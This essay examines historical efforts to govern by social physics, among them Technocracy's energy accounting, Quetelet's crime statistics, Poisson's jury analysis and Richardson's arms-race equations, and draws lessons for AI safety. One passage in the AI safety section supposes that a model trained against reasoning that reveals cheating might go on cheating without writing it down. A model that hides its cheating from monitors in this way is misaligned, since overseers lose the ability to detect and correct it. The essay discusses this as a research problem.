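# What past attempts to make governance a physical science teach AI safety theorising

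## What it means to make governance a physical science

Since the 1830s, astronomers, engineers and economists have tried to find laws of society as exact as the laws of physics, and many hoped to govern by those laws. The most literal attempt was Technocracy, a 1930s movement in the United States and Canada. Its leader, Howard Scott, defined the word in The Technocrats Magazine (1933) as "government by science". He and his engineers wanted to replace prices with energy accounting and politicians with technicians.

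### Energy in place of money

Scott (1933), in *Thermodynamic Interpretation of Social Phenomena*, started from the premise that every working part of a society converts energy, which instruments can measure in fixed units. Prices, he argued, depend on desire, which has no unit. So a board of about a hundred technical directors, the Continental Control, would run North America as a single plant. Every two years it would decide how much energy the continent could use, set aside what roads, hospitals and new factories needed, and divide the rest equally among adults over 25 as "energy certificates". The technocracy movement described this design in its textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*, and in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Energy Certificate* (1938). Nobody would be able to save, lend or sell a certificate, and it would expire at the end of the budget period.

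The data came from an Energy Survey of North America, which Scott directed at Columbia University. The survey was meant to trace a century of American production, employment and energy use. According to Adair's *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (1970), the team had finished about 150 of 3,000 planned charts when newspapers took up the story in August 1932. The economist Thayer Watkins relates that one early finding was that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 while output kept rising. This finding drew attention when around twelve million Americans were out of work.

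The attention lasted about six months. Temple (1944), a critic of the movement, dated its end to 1933, when attention shifted to Roosevelt's New Deal. Scott's organisation continued, and its membership probably peaked around 1938 to 1940, but it split in 1948. By the late 1960s, Adair counted 15 to 20 active members in Vancouver and could find no effect of the movement on wider society.

Technocracy is a useful example because the Technocrats openly aimed to find the quantities that govern society, find the equation that links them, and use it to steer. Scott had his quantity and a picture of how the steering would work. Every spent certificate would clear through one headquarters, which the Technocrats compared to the control panel of a power plant, and the directors would know from the daily totals "exactly what to do at all times".

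Scott's essay includes energy totals and a remark that the bell curve depicts "the law of the next arrival", but no equation for calculating next year's employment from this year's energy use. This gap matters because a control panel helps the operators of a power plant only if they already know how opening a valve changes the steam pressure. The Continental Control could not predict from a complete record of who bought what how people would respond when it changed their allotment.

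The Technocrats seem to have thought that measurement would be enough. Technocracy Inc. held that planning is impossible while any relevant factor remains unmeasurable, and concluded that price had to be eliminated. One could equally conclude that planning will always be partial. Adair saw in this a habit of treating whatever is easiest to measure as what matters most. The textbook's comparison of car tyres is a small example. A tyre that takes 120 units of energy to make and lasts 30,000 miles works out at 4 units per thousand miles, while one that takes 100 units and lasts 20,000 miles works out at 5. The longer-lasting tyre is therefore "better", but the comparison leaves out grip on wet roads.

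Scott's numbers also suffer from false precision, which means more exactness or certainty than the data, the measurement or the assumptions can support. He put American energy use at about 27,000 trillion British thermal units in 1929 and under 75 trillion a century earlier, and gave the increase as 353-fold. Dividing the two figures gives 360, and "under 75" and "about 27,000" are too rough to support three digits anyway. The increase was still enormous, and "several hundredfold" would have been fair. The planned working year is also too precise. The *Technocracy Study Course* sets it at 660 hours, in 165 days of four hours each. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that different Technocrats calculated three, four or five hours a day.

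The ambition was already a century old by then, and so was a dispute over its name. The French philosopher Auguste Comte used "social physics" for a general science of society's invariable laws, alongside the physics of the heavens and the earth. In 1835 the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet used the same term for the statistics of measurable human traits and acts, and Comte is said to have coined "sociology" to set his science apart from Quetelet's.

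### Six kinds of statement

All of these people made law-like claims, meaning claims that a given relation between quantities, or a given outcome, holds across a whole class of systems and not only in the cases observed. People arrive at such claims from quite different starting points, and it helps to distinguish six kinds of statement.

- A *law* is a relation that holds for every system of a given kind within a stated range of conditions, its domain. Squeeze a thin gas into half the volume at constant temperature and its pressure doubles, whichever gas it is.
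- A *regularity* is a pattern in the cases people have looked at. Traffic goes through the same phases of flow, at similar densities, on an English trunk road and a German autobahn.
- A *trend* is the path of one quantity over time. By Scott's figures, American energy use per head rose from at most 2,000 kilocalories a day in 1800 to more than 150,000 around 1930.
- A *mechanism* is an account of parts whose interaction produces a pattern. Households that move whenever too many neighbours differ from them will sort themselves into separate districts.
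- A *theorem* is a statement that follows by proof from its assumptions. If cars run for 5% of the day and could run for 50%, a tenth of the cars could cover the same mileage.
- An *analogy* carries the structure of one system over to another. A physicist may treat voters who sway their neighbours as if they were magnetic atoms pulling each other into line.

Scott's worst mistake was to treat a trend as a law. Energy use had risen for a century, and from this he concluded that "a progression once started must continue". But a rising trend can stop, so extending it with any confidence requires some explanation of what drives it and what could end it.

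A mechanism can supply that account, within limits, as the households in the list show. The example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Philip Ball describes in *Utopia theory* in Physics World. Schelling scattered agents of two colours over a grid with some empty squares. He picked agents at random and moved each one to a free square if it had more than a threshold number of neighbours of the other colour. Although the agents could be content in a slight minority, the grid separated into solid blocks of colour after a few moves. This discovery means that we cannot infer from a city's segregation that its residents are bigots. But the grid alone cannot establish that any actual city became segregated in this way. Laws, lenders and violence could produce the same pattern, and telling these causes apart requires evidence from the city itself.

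Theorems have a different weakness, which is that they can be valid even when their assumptions don't describe the system in question. The *Technocracy Study Course* used the sum about the cars, which is correct, to argue that the continent could do with far fewer of them. That conclusion is doubtful because people want cars at the same hours in different places, and the sum assumes this away. The assumptions are usually what needs debating, and rechecking the algebra won't settle whether they hold.

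The better case for a physics of society rests on analogy. Physicists found that different materials behave identically in certain respects. Near the point where the difference between liquid and gas disappears, argon and carbon dioxide share the same behaviour, which depends on the number of dimensions and whether the forces between particles act at short or long range. Physicists call this universality. If crowds and markets had the same property, one could find laws for them without understanding any individual person. Ball reports that many physicists believe this of some social phenomena, and the belief seems to have some merit for traffic, but it has to be tested separately for each phenomenon. If voters resemble magnets in one respect, a researcher has a reason to test whether elections behave like magnets in others, but not to assume that they do.

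### Old data, new data and control

Two further distinctions apply to all six kinds. One is between fitting old data and predicting new data. In August 1932 the Columbia group told the *New York Times* that its charts up to 1920 clearly indicated the coming Depression, though they put the crash in 1930 rather than 1929. By then the Depression was nearly three years old, and anyone with 150 charts and a known outcome can find a chart that leads up to it. A stricter standard is out-of-sample prediction, which means predicting data that played no part in building or fitting the model. Adair records that the Technocrats did make such predictions, forecasting that the price system would collapse in 1937, and later that it would collapse before 1940. When it survived both dates, they said the Second World War had rescued it. In 1948 one of the movement's magazines was still promising a collapse,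 but added, "Just how much longer no man knows."

Fitting known data has some value, and not every case deserves to be treated like Scott's. In the 1990s the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues modelled the alliances of the Second World War. They treated 17 nations as particles that attract or repel one another, estimated the forces from each nation's size and relations with the others, and looked for the groupings with the lowest "energy". One of the two stable groupings matched the real Axis and Allied camps except for Poland and Portugal. Seventeen nations can divide into two camps in 65,536 ways (counting the case where they all stand together), and only 154 of those misplace two nations or fewer. A blind guess would do that well about once in 400 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But the researchers knew how the war had lined up when they chose how to score friendship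 and enmity, and no calculation of odds can correct for that. The model also allowed a very different history, since the other stable grouping set most of Europe against the Soviet Union. Ball finds that grouping historically plausible, and it vanishes when the forces come from conditions in 1938 instead of 1936.

The other distinction is between a relation that holds under observation and one that also holds when someone uses it for control. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle back up doesn't prevent the storm. Economists and philosophers would say this relation is not invariant, because an invariant relation continues to hold when someone intervenes on the system, including when they use the relation itself to steer.

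At least one of the Technocrats' examples probably passes. Thousands of people crossed the Hudson at 125th Street in New York every day and almost nobody crossed at 116th Street, because the ferry ran from 125th. If the ferry had moved, the crowd would very likely have moved too. The *Technocracy Study Course* generalised from this that changing people's physical surroundings changes their behaviour "automatically". That may be true, but the rule leaves open *how* their behaviour changes, which is the hard part for most interventions.

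A relation can fail as a guide to policy even when it was measured correctly and nobody is trying to cheat. A model of marriage that Ball describes in Physics World shows how. The economists Paul Ormerod and Michael Campbell studied how the share of married people depends on financial incentives and social pressure. With weak social pressure, a bigger tax break means more marriages. Under strong pressure, the curve splits into a high-marriage and a low-marriage branch, and the same tax break can leave a population on either, depending on where it started. A government that measured the effect of its policy in one decade might therefore get a different result from the same policy in another. This is a result about a model, and real couples may behave differently.

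Energy accounting would have faced this problem on a large scale. Scott's data all came from an economy with prices, wages and savings, and he proposed to abolish all three at once. People who can save may well consume differently from people whose allowance expires every two years. The Technocrats expected the public to leave part of its allotment unspent, but they had never observed anyone living under such a rule.

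### Why AI safety has the same problem

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand. Training sets those numbers through many small adjustments that improve the model's performance on examples or tasks. In one common kind of training, the model's attempts receive a score, called the reward, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model's behaviour aims at and what its developers or users intended.

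Researchers test existing models extensively, but many of the field's worries are about systems that nobody has built yet. These may be more capable than any present model and may work for longer with less supervision. If such a system were badly misaligned, its developers might find out too late to correct it. Researchers therefore extrapolate from small models to large ones, from short tasks to long ones, and from tests to real-world use. Each step relies on a claim meant to hold beyond the observed cases.

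The problem of control arises just as directly, because developers want to act on what they learn. Suppose a model's written reasoning tends to reveal when it is about to cheat on a task, which makes the reasoning useful to monitor. If developers then train the model to stop producing such reasoning, it may stop cheating, or it may cheat without writing it down. The outcome depends on whether the link between the reasoning and the cheating is invariant under that training, and developers can't determine this just by observing the model beforehand.

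AI researchers can run controlled experiments much more easily than the social physicists could. Technocracy Inc. boasted of a scientist "whose laboratory was a Continent", but no one can rerun a continent's history under different conditions. An AI researcher can train a hundred small models, change one thing at a time and repeat the experiment. This makes it far easier to find regularities and to check whether they survive an intervention. It helps less in establishing where those regularities hold, because results from small models may not apply to large ones.

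Six historical attempts are documented well enough to provide tests for claims of this sort: Quetelet's statistics of crime, Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races and his statistics of wars, the gravity law for migration and trade, the Phillips curve linking unemployment and inflation, cybernetic planning in the Soviet Union and Chile, and the world models behind *The Limits to Growth*. Three kinds of claim in AI safety need such tests. The first is an equation for what happens when training optimizes too hard for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. The second is about how failure grows with the length of a task. The third consists of theorems and borrowed physics used to argue that advanced AI will fail in particular ways.

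## Quetelet's social physics and the constancy of crime

Adolphe Quetelet came to the study of society from astronomy. In 1823 he went to Paris to learn how to equip an observatory for Brussels. There he met Pierre-Simon Laplace and Siméon-Denis Poisson, mathematicians who knew how measurement errors behave and had begun to look for the same behaviour in social records. Laplace had found it in the yearly births of boys and girls in Paris (Ball, *The physical modelling of society*, 2002). The Brussels observatory took so long to build that Quetelet could not move in until 1832. Sawyer Sylvester, who translated Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831) into English, suspects that the delay is partly why Quetelet tried his new methods on people.

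### From errors to people

An astronomer who measures a star's position many times gets slightly different numbers. The air shimmers, the instrument sticks, and each small cause pushes the reading up about as often as down. On a graph the readings form a bell-shaped curve, with most near the middle and very few far out. The height of the curve at a distance *d* from the middle is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ, the standard deviation, measures how widely the readings scatter. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the astronomer takes an average, so the average of *n* independent readings has a typical error of only σ/√*n*, which for a hundred readings is a tenth of the typical error of one.

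Quetelet treated differences between people in the same way. He distinguished constant causes, such as age, sex and climate, which act on everyone in a group, from accidental causes, such as an illness or a chance quarrel, which push one person above the mean and another below it. As Jahoda explains in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (2015), Quetelet held that accidental causes cancel out across large numbers of people, so the mean of a trait with a bell-shaped distribution reflects a constant cause. The means of all the traits together made up the "average man", whom he compared to the centre of gravity of a body.

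An astronomer's average estimates a star's position, which exists whether or not anyone measures it. But there is no single correct height for the average of a thousand soldiers' heights to estimate. The heights vary because the soldiers differ, not because the measurements are flawed. The mean is still a useful summary and allows fair comparisons between groups, but the bell curve isn't evidence that the mean is a true value. The same shape appears wherever many small independent causes add up, whether or not there is a true value in the middle.

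In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, objected that the average man might not be possible. His point can be shown with two right-angled triangles, one with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and the other with sides of 5, 12 and 13. Averaging the corresponding sides gives a triangle with sides of 4, 8 and 9, which is not right-angled, because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81. Similarly, the average height, weight and length of each limb need not fit together into a body that could live. Quetelet had at first called the average man a fictional being, and a fiction is enough for comparing groups. Jahoda finds that Quetelet later treated the average man as a genuine type, and Cournot's objection applies to this later view.

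### A yearly budget of crime

Nobody can measure a criminal tendency directly, so Quetelet inferred it from its effects. He defined the propensity for crime as the probability that people in similar circumstances will commit a crime, and estimated it from court records. French men aged 21 to 25 were about as numerous as men aged 35 to 40, and over four years the courts dealt with roughly five thefts by the younger group for every three by the older. He concluded that the ratio of their propensities for theft was about five to three. He thought it impracticable to compare two individuals this way, because a man may commit no thefts while he is being observed, and he may change during that time.

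Quetelet took his figures from the annual criminal justice accounts that the French government had recently begun to publish, and he was astonished by how little they changed. Each year the assize courts, which heard serious cases, tried around 7,000 people and convicted about 61% of them. He called this a budget that the nation paid "with frightening regularity", more regularly than it paid its taxes.

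Courts know of only some of the crimes people commit. Quetelet openly acknowledged that his conclusions therefore assumed a nearly fixed ratio between the offences known to courts and judged and all the offences committed. Without such a ratio, he wrote, everything anyone had concluded from criminal statistics was "false and absurd". He expected the ratio to be close to one for murder and much lower for theft, and to depend on how active the police were and how willing victims were to complain.

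His main evidence that the ratio held steady was that the court figures were steady. This is weak evidence, because courts and prosecutors who can handle only a limited number of cases a year would also produce steady figures. The figures also depended on how the courts were organised. For example, in 1833 a new law moved many kinds of cases from the assize courts to lower ones, and the number of accused fell by about 600 from the year before.

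The table gives a longer series that includes Quetelet's four years, 1826 to 1829. *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (Poisson, 1837) took this series from the same accounts.

| Year | Accused | Condemned | Share condemned | Jurors needed to convict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 6,652 | 4,037 | 60.7% | 7 of 12 |
| 1826 | 6,988 | 4,348 | 62.2% | 7 of 12 |
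| 1827 | 6,929 | 4,236 | 61.1% | 7 of 12 |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 4,551 | 61.5% | 7 of 12 |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 4,475 | 60.7% | 7 of 12 |
| 1830 | 6,962 | 4,130 | 59.3% | 7 of 12 |
| 1831 | 7,606 | 4,098 | 53.9% | 8 of 12 |
| 1832 | 7,555 | 4,448 | 58.9% | 8 of 12, with milder penalties possible |
| 1833 | 6,964 | 4,105 | 58.9% | 8 of 12, with milder penalties possible |

(The last two rows leave out political cases. The English edition of Poisson has their conviction counts in reverse order, but the shares beside them settle which is which.)

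Quetelet used his four years of data to make an out-of-sample prediction for 1830. He expected one accused person for every 4,463 inhabitants, or about 7,170 in all, and 61 convictions per 100 accused. The actual count was 6,962, which was 3% below his forecast and close enough for a minister planning prisons. His forecast of the conviction share was off by 1.7 percentage points, about three times the error that chance alone would typically produce with 7,000 defendants.

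1830 was also a year of revolution. In Paris the conviction share fell to 60% after averaging 66% over the previous five years, and Poisson suspected that the upheaval had made jurors more lenient. Quetelet had allowed for changed causes, writing that if his forecast failed while France showed no apparent change, he would conclude that some cause had changed without his noticing. No failed forecast could then disprove the principle that constant causes have constant effects, because any failure would count as proof that a cause had changed.

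### How steady is steady?

The figures were clearly similar from year to year, and for decades Quetelet and his followers mostly took it for granted that they were as similar as a constant probability would make them. The German statistician Wilhelm Lexis devised a test of this assumption in the late 1870s, which Heiss describes in *Lexis, Wilhelm* (1968).

Even a constant probability produces some variation. A fair coin doesn't land heads exactly 500 times in every 1,000 tosses, and probability theory gives how much the count should vary. Lexis divided the variance of the actual figures, which is the average squared distance from their mean, by the variance that a constant probability implies. A constant probability would produce a ratio near 1. A ratio well above 1 means that the probability changed or the events were not independent, while a ratio well below 1 means that something kept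 the figures steadier than independent chances would.

The number of accused in Quetelet's four years averaged 7,171.5. The yearly figures were 183.5 below this mean, 242.5 below, 224.5 above and 201.5 above, which gives a sample variance of about 61,160 (dividing by three, one less than the number of years). If every inhabitant had the same small, independent chance of facing trial each year, the variance would be about equal to the mean. The actual variance was about 8.5 times that. The standard deviation was 247, or 2.9 times the 85 expected from a constant chance.

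The excess is far too large to be an accident of having only four years of data. Heiss reports a later result by the statistician Aleksandr Chuprov that, if the probability is constant, the variance of the ratio is about 2/(*n* − 1) for *n* samples. For four years this gives a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a constant probability could not plausibly produce a ratio of 8.5. Still, 247 is only 3.4% of 7,172. For planning purposes, Quetelet was right that the amount of crime before the courts barely changed, but he was wrong if he meant that each year was a fresh draw at the same odds.

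Most of the excess comes from property crime. Accusations of crimes against property jumped from 5,018 in 1827 to 5,552 in 1828 and stayed there, while accusations of crimes against the person fell gradually from 1,911 in 1827 to 1,791 in 1829. Calculated separately, the ratio is about 17 for property crime and about 1.8 for crime against the person. Quetelet noticed both changes and thought them slight.

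The test also assumes that accusations are independent, so a changing probability is not the only possible explanation for the excess variance. Offenders who work in gangs or copy each other arrive in court in clusters, which increase the variance even if the underlying tendency stays constant. Poisson's accounts allow a rough check, since they list about seven defendants for every five cases. Grouping on that scale would perhaps double the variance, if large groups were as rare as one would expect. This leaves most of the excess unexplained, unless gangs and imitators stood trial in many separate cases.

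A constant probability fits the conviction share much better. With a probability of 61.4% and some 7,200 defendants a year, the share should vary with a standard deviation of about 0.57 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 0.65. The ratio of the variances is about 1.3, and a constant probability would produce a ratio at least that high more than a quarter of the time. So Quetelet's data are compatible with a fixed chance of conviction.

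But they are not strong evidence for one. Adding 1825 and 1830 raises the ratio to about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a ratio that high less than 2% of the time. Nearly all of the increase comes from 1830. Poisson missed this because he compared the first three years with the last three, which averaged out the unusual year. The total also hid a decline within Quetelet's own period. The conviction share for crimes against the person fell every year, from 50.7% in 1826 to 46.6% in 1829, but property cases were more numerous and their conviction share was steadier, so the decline was hard to see in the total.

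### When France changed the jury

The conviction share fell after the law changed in 1831. Until then, seven of the twelve jurors had been enough to convict, although the judges had to step in when the vote was that close. The new law required eight, and within a year the share dropped from its six-year average of 60.9% to 53.9%.

Poisson showed that the size of the drop could be calculated from the old records. Between 1826 and 1830, juries had convicted by exactly seven to five in 1,911 of 26,883 cases, or 7.1%. Under the new rule, those defendants would have gone free. Subtracting 7.1 points from the old conviction rate of 60.9% gives 53.8%, almost exactly the rate under the new rule. He had presented the same calculation, in rounder numbers, to the Paris Academy of Sciences a year earlier in *Note sur le calcul des probabilités* (1836).

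The match to within 0.1 points was partly luck, since chance variation in a year's trials is about 0.6 points. Poisson also did the subtraction after he knew the answer, and he had to assume that close votes were as common per defendant as per case. If he had started from the 1830 figures alone, he would have expected 52.2%. Still, this was much better social physics than the earlier finding of constancy. A minister who knew only that juries convicted 61% of defendants could not have predicted what the new law would do. Poisson could work it out because he knew how the votes were distributed, and because jurors apparently kept voting as they had before.

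In a second change, in 1832, juries gained the power to find mitigating circumstances and so reduce the penalty. The conviction rate rose again, to 58.9%. Poisson wrote that only experience could have revealed the size of this effect. Raising the majority needed to convict changed the outcome of a given set of votes, but milder penalties changed how jurors voted. Jurors who had balked at a harsh sentence could now convict without imposing it. The effect was largest in crimes against the person, where the conviction rate went from 36% in 1831 to 46% over the next two years, while in property cases it went from 60% to 64%. Records of past behaviour are a poor guide once a policy gives people new reasons to behave differently, a problem economists later met on a larger scale.

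Belgium provides a cruder but bigger example. In the late 1820s the Low Countries used the French criminal code without juries, and Quetelet found that judges there convicted about 85 in 100 of the accused. He declined to say whether this was because judges were harsher or because prosecutors brought only stronger cases. After Belgium restored the jury in 1831, according to Poisson, the acquittal rate rose from about 18% to about 40%, close to the French level. The judges' severity seems to explain most of the difference, since prosecutors are unlikely to have started bringing much weaker cases at the same moment.

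Louis Poinsot, another mathematician at the Academy, accepted the use of probability in lotteries and insurance but called its application to moral matters "a kind of aberration of the mind". Poisson answered that a critic should point to an error in the calculation or a disagreement with observation. On conviction rates, Poisson had the better argument.

Poinsot's criticism was better founded when applied to another part of Poisson's work. Poisson also used the conviction data to estimate the probability that a juror votes correctly, which he put at 0.6786 for crimes against the person and 0.7771 for crimes against property. By a correct vote he meant one that the evidence was strong enough to justify, whatever the defendant had done. The calculation assumes that jurors make mistakes independently, although all twelve have heard the same trial and discussed it.

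More seriously, Poisson's equations have two solutions. The figures for crimes against the person fit equally well if jurors are right 68% of the time and 54% of defendants deserve conviction, or if jurors are right 32% of the time and 46% of defendants deserve it. Poisson chose the first solution because he assumed that jurors are more often right than wrong. That assumption is sensible but cannot be tested against the data, so giving the results to four decimal places is false precision. The same chapter contains his excellent calculation about the majority.

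### Buckle's quota

The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle drew a far larger conclusion from Quetelet's regularities. In his *History of Civilization in England* (1857), he argued that the condition of a society determines how many suicides it has, and that "a certain number of persons must put an end to their own life". He thought neither love of life nor fear of the next world could check this law. Jahoda points out that Quetelet had claimed laws only for large social aggregates, whereas Buckle extended them to every individual action. Ralph Waldo Emerson joked that, by this reasoning, *Punch* magazine must make exactly one capital joke a week. Buckle's book sold across Europe and set off a long quarrel about free will.

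Buckle was wrong to conclude that a certain number of people "must" kill themselves each year. If each person in a large population has a small, independent chance of suicide, the yearly total will be steady even though nobody is compelled and there is no quota to fill. Under a real quota, each death would make another less likely, so the totals would vary less than independent chances allow and the Lexis ratio would fall below 1.

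The figures for crime mostly go the other way, with a ratio of 8.5 for all the accused. Buckle's best case is killing, which he also cited. Quetelet listed 241, 234, 227 and 231 manslaughters in successive years, a ratio of only about 0.15. But independent events would give four numbers this close together about 7% of the time, so anyone who looks through enough categories will find such a set. Quetelet also believed that killers used the same means in the same proportions each year. In his own table, killings with knives were fairly steady at 39, 40, 34 and 46, but the number of people thrown down or drowned went from 6 to 16, then to 6 and 1.

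Quetelet had rejected Buckle's kind of fatalism two decades before Buckle published. MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* reprints a passage from 1835 in which he found the regularity of crime comforting on closer inspection. He reasoned that if the same causes always have the same effects, a society that changes its institutions, habits and education can expect less crime. He thought, however, that the causes at work in society could change only slowly. He may have been right about the tendency to commit crimes, but the jury law had already shown that a legislature can change what courts do with the accused, moving a seemingly fixed number by seven points in a year.

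### What lasted

Quetelet's most useful habit was to compare rates, meaning events per so many people of a given age, sex or region. Such comparisons soon overturned the belief, common among French politicians, that ignorance was the main cause of crime. In a letter that Quetelet printed at the end of his memoir, the lawyer André-Michel Guerry compared literacy among young men with crimes against the person in five regions of France. Literacy was lowest in the centre and the west, at around a quarter, and by 1829 these regions also had the fewest such crimes, about one for every 23,000 inhabitants. The south had somewhat higher literacy and about twice the rate of these crimes. A comparison of regions can't establish how schooling affects an individual, but this one was enough to refute the simple version of the theory.

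The same habit spread through public administration. Quetelet argued that doctors should compare treated patients with untreated ones, and noted that hospital death rates seemed to vary more with the hospital's management than with its remedies. Florence Nightingale, who campaigned for sanitary reform after the Crimean War with the help of the statistician William Farr, admired his chapter on medicine and filled her copy of his *Physique sociale* with notes. All of this required governments to count things consistently and publish the results, but it did not require an average man or a law of crime.

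Lexis's criticism of Quetelet also influenced later statistics. MacTutor's *Wilhelm Lexis* includes the historian Stephen Stigler's verdict that Lexis's models were too simple for most interesting applications, since few social series vary as little as a constant probability requires. But his idea of comparing two sources of variation proved more useful than his original application of it. Heiss traces a direct line from Lexis's ratio to the F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them and is central to modern analysis of variance. A medical researcher can use it to check whether patients on three drugs differ by more than patients on the same drug do. AI researchers make a related distinction when they separate bias from variance in a model's errors.

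Physics also borrowed from social statistics. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell read Buckle's *History* and found it "bumptious" but full of original matter. Soon afterwards he took up the theory of gases, where nobody could track the individual molecules. He assumed that their velocities scatter around the average according to the error curve, which he knew from Quetelet's work. In 1873 he wrote that the regularities of gases were of the same kind as those "explained by Laplace and wondered at by Buckle". Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who showed in 1872 why gas molecules settle into Maxwell's distribution, also compared molecules to individuals in a population.

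Ball suggests that Maxwell might not have dared to give up tracking particles without the example of social statistics. That is hard to know, since Rudolf Clausius had already applied probability to gases in 1857. Maxwell seems to have taken confidence and the bell curve from social statistics. The method worked far better on gases than it ever had on people, because nitrogen molecules are identical, unlike the inhabitants of France, and because there are so many of them. A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so chance variations in their number come to less than one part in a billion, compared with more than 1% for 7,000 defendants.

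Quetelet's concept of the average man has a worse record. In 1831 he wrote that deviations from the average constitute ugliness in the body, vice in morals and sickness in health. According to Jahoda, he came to see the average man as the most beautiful, moral and intelligent of people. Nothing in the statistics supports this. The idea comes from astronomy, where a measurement's distance from the average is error, and applying it to people treats ordinary variety as a defect.

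Francis Galton, an English scientist, used Quetelet's curve to describe how mental ability is distributed. Quetelet had treated the average as the ideal, but Galton considered it mediocre and wanted more people at the upper end. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock by breeding, and in the following century governments in the United States, Germany and elsewhere forcibly sterilised people in its name. Quetelet proposed nothing of the kind, and Galton's belief that ability is mostly inherited was his own. But Quetelet had taught his readers to place people on a single curve and judge their worth by their position on it.

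## Richardson's equations for arms races and statistics of wars

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was an English physicist and Quaker who pioneered weather forecasting by calculation. He worked on his forecasting book while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War, and in those years he also began to write equations for the causes of war. No publisher brought out his two large books on war until 1960. *Arms and Insecurity* contains a theory of how arms races work, and *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* counts wars and looks for patterns in their timing and size. His statistical work has held up much better than his theory of arms races.

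### Two nations reacting to each other

Richardson described an arms race between two nations with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two nations' levels of armament, and dx/dt is how fast the first nation's level changes. The term *ky* makes the first nation arm faster the more heavily armed its rival is. The term −*ax* slows it down as its own arms become a burden, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constant *g* stands for its grievances, which push it to arm whatever the rival does, and a contented nation has a negative *g*. The second equation works the same way for the rival.

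The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*). To see whether the nations stay near this balance, suppose the second nation adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first nation then adds *k*/*a* units, at which point the extra fatigue offsets the extra fear. The second nation responds with *l*/*b* times as much, so its original unit leads it to add another *kl*/*ab* units. If *kl* is smaller than *ab*, each round of reaction is weaker than the last and the balance is stable, but if *kl* is larger, each round is stronger and arms grow without limit. With *a* and *b* equal to 1, the second nation adds another quarter of a unit when *k* and *l* are 0.5, but another four units when they are 2.

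The formal derivation gives the same condition. Small departures from the balance grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. Both solutions for λ are real, with sum −(*a* + *b*) and product *ab* − *kl*. If *ab* exceeds *kl*, both are negative and departures die away. If *kl* exceeds *ab*, one is positive and departures grow.

Grievances do not appear in this condition. Two nations can therefore race even if they have no grievances, provided they are frightened enough of each other and start with enough arms. If two nations with grievances scrapped all their weapons, they would begin rearming at once, at rates *g* and *h*. Richardson concluded that much of what people condemn as aggression is really defensiveness.

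This is an insight into how fear can feed on itself, but it depends on what nations react to. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* works through a variant in which each nation reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. The balance is then stable however strongly the nations react. Richardson rejected this variant because arms races do occur. That was sensible, but it means he chose his equations partly because they could produce runaway arms races, so the fact that they do cannot count as evidence for them.

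### A straight line through four points

Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He first had to define *x*. In 1935 he had described it as preparedness for war, but in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938) he redefined it as threats minus co-operation. He measured threats by defence budgets and treated co-operation, mainly trade, as a constant to subtract.

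He also assumed that the two alliances had the same reaction strength (*k* = *l*) and fatigue (*a* = *b*). Adding the two equations then gives d(*x* + *y*)/dt = (*k* − *a*)(*x* + *y*) + *g* + *h*. If this is right, a graph of the yearly increase in total spending against total spending should be a straight line with slope *k* − *a*. The budgets, in millions of pounds, were as follows.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Gap between the alliances |
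|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

Five years give four yearly increases, and the four points lie almost perfectly on a line with a slope of 0.73, all within £0.9 million of it. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's amazement at the "marvelously good fit". He thought it showed that foreign politics had a machine-like quality, somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

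Richardson then extended the line down to the point where spending would stop growing, at about £194 million. He took this as the amount of defence spending that the goodwill between the alliances could have covered. In his account, the race began because they spent £199 million in 1909. This is false precision, because it makes the origin of a world war depend on a margin of 2.5% in the budgets of four countries with four currencies. It also implies that a slightly smaller total in 1909 would have prevented the race, a claim about control that nobody had tested.

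The good fit is also less informative than it looks. The straight line means only that total spending above £195 million slightly more than doubled every year, from £4.2 million to 9.8, 19.9, 43.7 and 94.0. Anything that makes budgets compound would produce this. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that the growth could come from each country's own military-industrial complex, or from both sides reacting to a third country.

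Richardson's table allows a better test if the two alliances are kept separate instead of added together. Under his assumptions, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the alliances' spending should approach a fixed value, in steps that shrink by more than half each year. Instead the gap widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and then narrowed by 6.9. Without the assumption that the alliances were alike, each has three coefficients to fit to four points. The best-fitting coefficients also have the wrong signs, because they make each alliance's increases go up with its own spending and down with its rival's. Four points are too few to show either that the alliances behaved this way or that Richardson was right.

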